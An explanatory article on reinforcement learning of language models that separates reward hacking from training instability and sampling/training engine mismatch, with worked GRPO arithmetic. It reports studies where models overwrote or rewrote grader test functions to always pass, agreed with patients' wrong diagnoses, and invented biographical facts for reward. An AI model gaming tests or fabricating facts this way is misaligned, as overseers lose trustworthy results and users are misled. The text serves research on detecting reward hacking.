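# Telling training instability from reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models

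## What does a reward curve measure in this kind of training?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own attempts, whereas ordinary training has the model imitate existing text. Developers apply it after the main training on text, mostly to mathematics and programming, because a program can check the results. In a typical setup, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model writes a full solution, and a rule-based grader compares the boxed final answer with the known one, or compiles the code and runs it on prepared test cases. The reward curve plots the average score at each training step. In a healthy run it climbs for hundreds or thousands of steps and then levels off. In some runs it jumps suddenly or drops to near zero, and the developers have to find out why.

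The model may have found an exploit, a behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the grader or the environment without doing the intended task. Reward hacking occurs when training reinforces the exploit until it is common in the model's outputs. Alternatively, the grader may work as intended while the optimization process has failed, which is instability. The most visible form of instability is a collapse, an abrupt, severe drop in training reward, usually with a drop in accuracy on separate test problems.

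### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, divides a training step into six stages and adds a seventh that is easy to overlook.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. An inference engine, a program such as vLLM built for fast text generation, samples a group of complete responses to each prompt. Each response is a rollout. The engine also records the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that it sampled.
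3. The grader scores each rollout.
4. The training program converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group.
5. A training engine, such as FSDP, runs the model over the finished rollouts to get its current probability for each token, and combines these with the advantages into a loss.
6. The training engine computes the gradient of that loss and adjusts the weights.
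7. The new weights go to the inference engine, which uses them for the next batch.

This kind of training uses large batches of responses. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning, sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 weight updates on the resulting 8,192 rollouts. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 responses to each of 128 problems, followed by four updates. By the last update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the rollouts, a gap known as staleness. There can also be engine mismatch, where the separate programs that handle sampling and training give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

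### From scores to weight changes

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model, or "policy", gives response y to prompt x. The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, moves the weights along

∇J = average over sampled responses of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the reward. The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely, and the reward sets how far to go. The formula holds only if the responses came from the same policy π whose gradient the training engine computes.

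Raw reward is a poor multiplier. A score of 1 on an easy question means much less than a score of 1 on a hard one, so most methods subtract a baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected score. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with the group itself, and GRPO, their method, is now the common starting point for this kind of training. The advantage of response i is

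Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the response gets the same value.

If one response in a group of 16 is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the other fifteen get 0, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct response then has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.87, and each incorrect one has −0.0625 / 0.242, or about −0.26. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); code that divides by 15 gives advantages of 3.75 and −0.25. If the grader gave +1 and −1, as in DAPO, the advantages would be the same, because the normalization removes any shift or rescaling of the reward. The logged mean reward, however, would be −0.875 instead of 0.0625, so the height of a reward curve can't be interpreted without knowing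 the scoring rule.

If all 16 responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In Verma's first run, no attempt succeeded, so there was nothing to reinforce and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. A flat curve like this is easy to mistake for a stable run.

The same arithmetic explains why rewarded behaviour tends to take off suddenly. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). When one response in a thousand succeeds, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, or roughly eight groups in a batch of 512. A lone success in one of those groups has an advantage of 3.87. As successes multiply, the advantage of each one shrinks (it is 1 when half the group succeeds), but their combined effect, p times the advantage, grows until p reaches one half. This should produce a long plateau, a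 steep climb and then a levelling-off, though only roughly, because real networks also carry over what they learn from one prompt to another. The calculation uses only the scores, so a correct proof and a trick that fools the grader get the same 3.87.

### Clipping

Since one batch serves several updates, GRPO borrows a brake from PPO. For each token the training engine forms the importance ratio r, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The quantity to maximize is the average over tokens of

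min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip holds r inside the stated band. The usual ε is 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the gradient vanishes once r exceeds 1.2, because the token has already become 20% more likely. For a token with negative advantage it vanishes below 0.8.

Yu and colleagues showed that this limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. They raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 to let rare tokens increase more. DeepSeek-AI set ε much higher, to 10, in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, and commented that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens and high values may cause instability.

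Clipping is also one-sided. It stops an update from overshooting in the direction that the advantage favours, but it does not bound the damage when the ratio is wrong in the other direction. If a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen to 3, for example, the minimum is the unclipped term, 3A, and the token's gradient is weighted three times as heavily as it would be at a ratio of 1.

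### What the log contains

Training software records about two dozen numbers at each step. The definitions below follow the documentation in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* and RLinf's *Training Metrics*, except for validation accuracy, which comes from a separate evaluation.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average score of the batch's rollouts, including any bonuses and penalties |
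| Validation accuracy | Share of held-out problems that the model solves at periodic checks, with no training on them |
| Surrogate loss | The clipped objective with its sign reversed, averaged over the batch |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector, a measure of how strongly the batch pushes on the weights |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens whose importance ratio lies outside the clipping band |
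| Entropy | Average spread of the next-token probabilities; zero if one token has all the probability |
| KL divergence to the reference | Distance between the current model and a reference copy, often the model at the start of training |
| KL divergence, old to new | Distance between the model before and after an update |
| Response length | Average number of tokens per rollout |

The mean reward is often the sum of several rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained only with reinforcement learning, received an accuracy reward plus an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Verma warns of runs in which the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at 0, which looks like progress if only the total is plotted. Plotting each reward separately shows which one is rising, and Hugging Face's library logs them separately.

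The value of the surrogate loss is a very poor measure of the model's skill, which misleads people used to other kinds of machine learning, where a falling loss means a better model. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1 and the advantages within each group sum to zero, so GRPO's loss is zero (leaving aside any KL term) whether the model solves 5% of the problems or 95%. The loss exists to supply a gradient, which is not zero at that point.

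Of the two KL divergences, the one to the reference model is often missing. The original GRPO objective subtracts it as a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, to keep the model near its starting point. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Hugging Face's library now sets β to zero by default and logs this divergence only when β is not zero.

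Yu and colleagues take very low entropy to mean that the model has stopped trying alternatives, and they report that very high entropy tends to come with gibberish and repetition. They watch response length together with validation accuracy to judge whether a run is deteriorating. They found that training reward rose steadily in most experiments, but its final level often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting. So the reward curve is a weak guide to how good the model is, even without an exploit or a collapse.

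### What can move a point on the curve

Each point on a reward curve is the average score a grader gives to the answers sampled from one version of the model on a batch of prompts. A change in the prompts, the model, the sampler or the grader can move the curve.

The choice of prompts alone makes the average reward vary a fair amount from step to step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step, with 16 responses to each. If the reward is pass/fail, the model succeeds half the time, and all 512 responses are independent, the standard deviation of the batch average is about 2 percentage points. But some questions are harder than others, so responses to the same question are correlated and the standard deviation is larger. It reaches about 9 points in the extreme case where the model solves each question either always or never. The draw of questions alone can explain a one-step change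 of that size.

Changing the sampler's settings can permanently shift the curve. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum response length for R1-Zero from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both performance and response length jumped at that step. The configuration change caused the jump, but someone who saw only the curves might suspect an exploit or a sudden advance in the model's reasoning.

Graders can also give wrong rewards when the model isn't exploiting them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) traces a significant portion of the failures in training a coding model to the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the model's programs, rather than to the learning algorithm. In one case, wrong environment variables corrupted the grader's verdict on roughly 6% to 7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards. That is about one response in every group of 16. If the flips were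 random, a model with a true success rate of 80% would show about 76%, and fixing the fault mid-run would raise the curve by about four points with no change in the model. The flips harm learning more than they distort the average. A single false success among 15 failures gets an advantage of 3.87, and a single false failure among 15 successes gets −3.87, so the wrongly graded response influences the update more than any other in its group. Such a fault is neither training instability nor reward hacking, because the optimizer is working correctly and the model isn't exploiting anything.

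### Exploit and instability

Shao and colleagues wrote the gradient of many training methods in one general form with three components: the data source, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns rewards into a multiplier for each token's gradient. Reward hacking arises from the reward function. The optimizer makes high-scoring responses more common, but the scores no longer track the task. DeepSeek-AI observed this when using a reward model, a neural network trained to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. Instability arises from the data source or the algorithm. Even when the scores are accurate, the weights can move in directions that the scores do not justify, because the samples came from a different distribution than the gradient formula assumes or because the steps are too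 large.

An exploit changes what earns reward, while an instability changes how the weights move. Dong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between exploitable graders and distortions of the optimization objective.

The shape of the reward curve does not reliably separate instability from reward hacking. An exploit usually raises reward as it spreads, but reward will drop just as sharply if someone fixes the grader mid-run and the exploit stops working. Instability usually ends in a fall in reward, though training on stale samples can raise it first. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learving via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) lists badly tuned settings, a misspecified reward, reward hacking and engine mismatch as possible causes of the same collapse, and describes them as deeply entangled. A jump in reward can also be a real gain in skill. In *RL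 Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts. For some 450 steps, under 1% of its programs passed every test, and then the pass rate jumped to nearly 100%.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same run. Dong and colleagues note that spurious signals from a flawed grader can destabilize training. An exploit found in the rollouts of a collapsed run is one thing that went wrong, but it may not be what caused the reward to fall.

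## What does the discovery of an exploit look like in the training record?

An exploit usually starts as a rare accident among a model's rollouts, so the reward curve tends to stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply, as it does for any rewarded behaviour that is rare at first. A calculation with one prompt and two behaviours explains most of this shape.

### Why the rise is slow and then steep

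Suppose that, on a given prompt, the model uses the exploit with probability p and otherwise makes an ordinary attempt. The exploit earns D more reward than an ordinary attempt. The probability depends on a single adjustable number θ, the logit, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is how a language model's last layer turns scores into probabilities when there are two options.

The expected reward is the reward of an ordinary attempt plus pD. Its slope with respect to θ is D p(1 − p), so plain policy gradient with learning rate η changes θ at the rate

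dθ/dt = η D p(1 − p)

where t counts updates. The slope of p with respect to θ is also p(1 − p), and multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = η D p²(1 − p)²

While an exploit's probability is close to zero, an exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. It appears in a tenth as many samples, so it is reinforced a tenth as often, and the same small change in its logit raises its probability by only a tenth as much.

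GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here is D√(p(1 − p)). The gap D cancels:

dp/dt = η (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

An exploit that earns slightly more than an ordinary attempt therefore spreads as fast as one that earns much more. Integrating the two equations gives how long each stage takes.

| Share of responses using the exploit | Plain policy gradient, in units of 1/(ηD) | GRPO, in units of 1/η |
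|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 11 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 14 |

Under plain policy gradient, the exploit rate takes about 37 times as long to rise from 0.1% to 10% as from 10% to 90%. Under GRPO the ratio is between five and six, which still looks like a plateau followed by a sharp rise.

Every time in the table is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which changes the shape of the curve, but each step remains proportional to the learning rate. If the learning rate varies during the run, the times depend on its sum over the steps. With a cosine schedule that falls to zero, about 82% of that sum comes in the first half of the run, so an exploit that is still very rare at the midpoint may never take off.

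The equations describe the average update and leave out clipping, any KL penalty and sampling noise. The GRPO version also assumes large groups. In a group of 16, the only response that uses the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas the large-group formula gives 31.6 at p = 0.001. Small groups therefore slow the early growth, and the first stage takes more than five times as long as the table shows. At that stage GRPO behaves much like plain policy gradient, with growth proportional to p².

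### Finding the exploit and amplifying it

Training can't reinforce an exploit that no rollout contains. If each response has a 0.1% chance of using the exploit and a step has 256 rollouts, the chance of at least one exploit in the step is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%, so the first should appear after four or five steps on average. At that rate, training spends most of the period of flat reward making the exploit more common, and the saved rollouts contain examples of it long before the reward jumps.

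For a much rarer exploit, the search takes up most of the wait. If the probability is one in 100,000 per rollout, only about 0.26% of steps contain an example, and a run of 400 steps has roughly a 36% chance of never producing one. The length of the search depends on the number of rollouts and on whether other changes in the model happen to make the exploit more likely. The learning rate has no direct effect on it.

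A real run also has many prompts, which favours exploits that work on all of them. A trick that disables the grader can work unchanged on every programming problem, while a correct solution to one problem may help little with the next. In the simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, discovering a high-reward action steers later learning towards it. When two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, as an exploit and a correct solution do if both get full marks, training can also exaggerate whichever one the model favoured at the start.

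Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures on a trait, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. By the same logic, a trick tied to one grader has an advantage only in runs where that grader scores a large share of the tasks.

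### Test overwriting in a small coding model

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an open environment in which the whole process is visible. Wong, Engels and Nanda built it and trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, using GRPO with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed all the tests.

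The prompt mentions that the function run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's own code defines a function with that name, it replaces the grader's, and the real tests never run. The researchers did not tell the model about this loophole or fine-tune the model to use it. During training, the model found several ways to exploit it, including a test function that returns immediately and one that prints values instead of checking them. The researchers could identify exploits with certainty by also running each solution against the real tests.

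The experiment used ten seeds, each trained for 400 steps. A run counted as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct solutions, and without intervention all ten runs met that criterion. An earlier version of the environment used the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the same batch size. There, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its responses before training, and the exploit became dominant after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of those 200-step runs, the model was hacking on about 79% of held-out problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests.

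At a starting rate of 0.09%, the model would make around 18 attempts in the first 80 steps even if training had no effect on the rate. Some of these would have failed, but the model most likely found the loophole early, and the exploit spread too slowly to affect the average during those steps.

The mean reward can hide an exploit's early growth. When hacking broke out in the later experiments, the model was solving about 35% of problems. If nearly all its code compiled, an ordinary attempt earned about 1.55 on average, compared with 3.5 for a successful exploit. An exploit used in 1% of responses would therefore raise the mean reward by about 0.02. Random sampling of problems and responses alone would make the mean vary from step to step with a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.36, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty. The exploit has to reach roughly 5% to 20% of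 responses before it is visible above this noise, and by then its steep growth has begun. Plotting the exploit's share of responses on a logarithmic scale would show the growth much earlier, but this requires a way to recognize the exploit.

### When honest work pays too little

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Hacking emerged in 100% of the runs on the hard set and 60% of those on the easy set, where it began 70 steps later on average. Part of that delay may come from the definition of onset, because exploits have to outnumber correct solutions, which are more common on the easy set. When the researchers continued the easy runs to 800 steps, the hacking rate changed only slightly, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay hacking.

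The two-behaviour calculation can account for this if an ordinary attempt succeeds with probability s and then earns the same full reward as the exploit. While the exploit is rare, its average advantage in a large group is √((1 − s)/s). That is 2.0 when the model solves 20% of problems and about 1.0 when it solves 49%, so the exploit should initially grow about half as fast on the easy set. On a problem that the model always solves, the exploit has no advantage. The calculation wrongly treats all problems as equally hard, but the predicted direction agrees with the experiment.

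Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same dependence in a similar environment, with a less simple path to the exploit. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and gave the models write access to the test function without prompting them to use it. Both models went through three phases in each of five seeds:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still checked the answer, and the model's own solution could not pass them.
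2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded on medium and hard ones.
3. After about step 25, test rewriting returned in a form that worked. The models replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this version came to dominate training.

A count of attempts to tamper with the tests would therefore show a peak, a dip and a second rise, while reward stayed low until the third phase. Because the early attempts earned little reward, they were not strictly exploits, and training made them less common. Wu and Tang suggest that the model learned more about what would pass from its honest attempts in the second phase. They did not test this directly, and the growth equation allows a simpler explanation, that the print-statement version was rare at first and took time to become common.

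Wu and Tang have stronger evidence on what brings the exploit back. When trained on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did enter it. In a second experiment, they kept the problems fixed and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the second phase for both models. Because the problems were the same throughout, this shows that the supply of honest reward affects when the exploit returns.

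After 200 steps on the medium and hard problems, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of held-out problems when it had write access, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9%. Without write access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of these problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8% for its copy. The reward curve can therefore be near its ceiling when the model has become much worse at the task. Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, compared with 68.2% for the copy trained without the loophole. This suggests it had kept much of its general coding ability but largely stopped using it on LeetCode problems.

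### After the jump

Groups in which every response earns full reward contribute no gradient. If a fraction p of responses use the exploit and all the others fail, p¹⁶ of the groups of 16 will have no failures. That is about 19% of groups when p is 0.9 and 85% when p is 0.99. As p approaches 1, fewer groups contribute a gradient, and the reward curve levels off just below the maximum.

The step-to-step noise should shrink too. In Wong and colleagues' setup, a pass rate of 35% would vary by at least 3 percentage points between steps, while a pass rate of 99%, with failures scattered at random, would vary by only about 0.6 points. An exploit that works on every problem also removes the variation from the mix of easy and hard problems.

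Once a run is saturated, the reward does little to bring back honest work. A correct solution with overwritten tests earns the same reward as a wrong one with overwritten tests, so the grader does nothing to preserve correct solutions. In some runs of the earlier environment, correct solutions with overwritten tests became less common near the end, and plain hacks replaced them. A KL penalty still counteracts this shift, but both research groups gave it a weight of only 0.001.

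The gradient doesn't necessarily disappear, because GRPO's normalization magnifies whatever reward differences remain within a group. If 15 of 16 responses exploit the grader successfully and one fails, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87. If the grader also gives a small bonus for style or length, that bonus alone can produce advantages of ordinary size even when every response passes. Training then continues at nearly full strength on a part of the reward that had little effect before.

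### Exploits that grow without a jump

The flat stretch exists only if the exploit starts rare. Under the GRPO equation, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses takes 63/η updates to reach half of them, while one that starts at 20% takes 3/η. Flattery, agreement and padding answers with detail are often common before reinforcement learning begins.

Wong and colleagues built two environments of this gradual kind. In the first, the model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The grader gives 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Qwen3-4B already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, and it did so more often as training went on. The exploit spread even though a correct answer earned twice the reward. The cancelling of D helps explain this, because on a question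 that the model never answers correctly, GRPO gives half credit the same advantage it would give full credit.

The second environment asks for a one-paragraph biography and rewards detail, factual correctness and writing quality, with double weight on detail. The exploit is to invent facts. Each extra claim earns slightly more reward, up to 15 claims, so the model can learn the exploit gradually instead of having to find a complete trick at once. Over 200 training steps, the average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and quality from 0.47 to 0.39. Even with equal weights on the three parts, the total score rose from 0.96 to 1.46. The total alone would look like steady improvement, even though the biographies were making more claims and becoming less accurate.

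A threshold can make the gradual growth of an exploit look sudden. Wong and colleagues count a biography as a hack when its detail score exceeds 0.70 and its correctness is below 0.20, so the count can rise sharply when many responses meet both conditions at around the same step, even if the text changes only slightly from step to step.

Averaging curves across runs makes sudden jumps look more gradual. If ten runs each jump within 10 steps, but the jumps begin at different times over a span of 70 steps, the average curve climbs for about 80 steps. Anyone looking for a jump therefore has to start with the individual curves.

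## How can the sampling and training software disagree, and what does that do to reward?

Reward can also collapse when the grader is sound and the model has found no exploit. One possible cause is a mismatch between the inference engine and the training engine. The two usually give the same token very similar probabilities, but over a long run the small differences and a few large ones can make a rising reward fall.

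### Sources of the mismatch

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Most language models now train in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds two to three significant decimal digits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A language model performs billions of additions for each token. GPU programs do many of them in a more precise format and round only when they store a result, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

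The two engines add numbers in different orders because their developers optimized them for different work. An inference engine extends many responses one token at a time, while a training engine processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Each has its own kernels, which are small GPU programs for single operations such as matrix multiplication. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, kernels for large batches spread the examples over the GPU's cores, and kernels for small batches split the work within one example.

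The order of addition can depend on how many other requests the engine is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, examines why language-model services give varying answers to the same question even when they always pick the most likely token. The main reason, according to a passage Willison quotes, is that the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also change a model's responses. In reasoning models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

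Large models run on several GPUs at once, and the two engines usually divide the model differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues studied tensor parallelism, in which each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then added together, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the sum is grouped. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, found a larger discrepancy in models with linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual attention mechanism. In these models, training software processes text in chunks, while inference software processes it token by token. The two algorithms are mathematically identical, but their outputs for a single layer differed by as much as 0.25.

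To save time, some developers knowingly widen the gap between sampling and training by generating rollouts in FP8, an 8-bit format, and training in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that this discrepancy worsens with model size in mixture-of-experts models.

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of mismatch. In each layer, a router scores many small sub-networks, the experts, and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If the lowest-scoring expert chosen and the highest-scoring expert left out have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, and every later layer works on the changed result. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the raw scores that the two engines produce for possible next tokens. In an ordinary model,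 the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but a minority were very large, and these grew as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

Faulty record-keeping can add a gap unrelated to rounding. Samplers often adjust the model's probabilities before drawing a token, such as by changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM's then-new engine did not directly return the adjusted probabilities, so they patched it. Without such a patch, the training program can compare two different quantities.

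### From one token to a whole response

For a token yₜ that follows the prompt x and the earlier tokens, the per-token gap is

δₜ = log π_train(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_rollout(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

with both engines using the same weights. A gap of 0.01 means that the training engine's probability is about 1% higher.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) shows the gap in one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving a competition problem: "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engines agree closely on most of the words, but at "that", the training engine's most likely token is a colon with a line break, at a probability of 56%. In a GRPO run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability gap in each batch was small, but the largest came close to 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

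The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gaps between the engines add up. If the gaps are independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, their total over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √8000, or about 0.89. One standard deviation then changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of 2.4, although the engines differ by only about 1% on a typical token. If every error were 0.01 in the same direction, the total would be 80. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this total on responses to competition problems and found that it got worse with length in BF16.

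A single token can contribute more to the mismatch than all the others combined. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026), a report on a model for text, images and sound, describes responses that went wrong during reinforcement learning on questions about images. Often only a few tokens in a response, and sometimes only one, showed a severe mismatch. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens differed by around 0.001 on average. The gap for that token is log(0.01/0.4), or −3.7, about four times the spread that 8,000 ordinary gaps produced in the calculation above.

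These tokens do harm out of proportion to their number. The training engine gives such a token almost no probability, so it is effectively noise, yet it enters the training data and the rest of the response continues from it. The LongCat team counted the responses in each batch with at least one token whose probabilities in the two engines differed by more than 0.4. That count rose together with entropy and the gradient norm, and reward eventually declined.

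### Separating the mismatch from other causes

The policy-gradient formula assumes that responses are sampled from the policy being updated, but with a mismatch they come from π_rollout while the gradient is computed for π_train. Responses that the inference engine produces too often get too much weight, and the average update no longer points in the direction that raises expected reward. Qi and colleagues describe a second problem, the deployment gap. Training improves the model as the training engine computes it, but the reward curve measures a slightly different model because the inference engine generates the rollouts.

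Yao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025, with examples of tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. The next month, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed GRPO runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, using 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

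The usual fixes did not help. Some of the four runs made four updates per batch, but others made only one, so staleness could not explain all the failures. Liu and colleagues therefore began to suspect a mismatch between the sampling and training engines. They reached this suspicion by ruling out other explanations, so they could have missed a cause they had not considered.

The May 2026 study tested the suspicion with a purpose-built inference engine, VeXact, whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP training engine bit for bit. VeXact runs the same model code as the training engine, and its kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Comparing a VeXact run with an otherwise identical vLLM run isolates the effect of the mismatch.

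For the first comparison, the researchers used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which removed staleness, and without clipping, which might have hidden or distorted the effect. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on the mathematics problems from DAPO and validated it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Rollout engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
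|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, and its gradient norm also showed disturbances. The VeXact run kept improving. Qwen3-1.7B, which has no expert routing, showed the same contrast on an easier set of problems, so the effect does not depend on routing.

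One pair of runs can't rule out luck, because once the engines choose a different token, the two runs see different responses and diverge for reasons unrelated to the size of the mismatch. The 30B comparison used a single seed, but the researchers repeated their GRPO comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds, and VeXact remained stable in all three. They also found VeXact more stable with Llama 3.2 and with a different set of problems. The evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse is therefore strongest for small models on mathematics, with one supporting comparison on the larger model.

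### Two ways for GRPO to fail

The denominator of GRPO's importance ratio is a token's probability under the older weights. When the training and inference engines compute different values for that probability, the program can either recompute it with the training engine or use the value the inference engine recorded. The study tested both options on Qwen3-1.7B, and both failed, while the VeXact run's training reward stayed at around 0.93.

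With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, then dropped again after about step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665. With passed-through probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

In the LongCat team's example of an outlier, a token has a probability of 0.4 in the inference engine and 0.01 in the training engine. With recomputation, its ratio at the first update is 0.01/0.01, or 1, so clipping does nothing and the token gets full weight, as if the engines agreed. With pass-through, the ratio is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. If the advantage is positive, the token's gradient gets 2.5% of its normal weight, and if it is negative, clipping removes the gradient.

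Pass-through handles that token well, but the reverse case is dangerous. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the inference engine and 0.4 in the training engine has a ratio of 40. Clipping removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive, but if its advantage is negative, the one-sided rule doesn't limit the ratio, and the gradient is 40 times its normal size.

The researchers measured how recomputation biases the update by calculating each token's contribution to the loss as −(r − 1)A, where r is the importance ratio and A the advantage. This has the same gradient as the usual unclipped loss but equals zero when the ratio is 1. With VeXact, the contributions were the same whichever engine supplied the older probability. With vLLM, they stayed near zero when the older probability came from the inference engine, but split by the sign of the advantage when it came from the training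 engine. The upward shift was larger for tokens with negative advantage, which means that r was above 1 on average for these tokens, so tokens from below-average responses were becoming more likely. Random noise would not differ consistently by sign, and a consistent bias can build up over many updates.

The logged KL divergence between the old and new policy did not show the problem when the training engine recomputed the old policy's probabilities. The researchers averaged two common estimates over tokens, −log r and (r − 1) − log r. Both stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward lost more than half its value. Both probabilities in the ratio r came from the training engine, so the estimates measured only how far an update moved that engine's version of the model. The first estimate can also be positive or negative, so large values can cancel in the average. When the inference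 engine's probabilities were passed through instead, both estimates rose visibly. A flat KL curve is therefore weak evidence against engine mismatch unless one of the two probabilities comes from the inference engine.

Pass-through uses the correct older probability and still fails. According to the study, this is because the optimizer follows the gradient of the training engine's calculation, and a change that makes a token more likely there may not make it more likely in the inference engine. To test this, the researchers took the first 10 steps of a run with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and recalculated the probabilities of the tokens used in each update after it was applied. For 17.3% of the tokens, the probability had fallen when the advantage was positive or risen when it was negative. With VeXact, every token's probability moved in the correct direction.

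The 17.3% figure counts reversals in direction, whatever their size. When a token's probability barely changes, a tiny rounding error can reverse the sign of the change, so some of these reversals may be harmless. The measurement also covers only 10 early steps, on a different set of problems from the run whose reward fell to 0.4. It shows that updates don't always carry over correctly between the engines, but the link to the later fall in reward is an inference.

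### Corrections to the update

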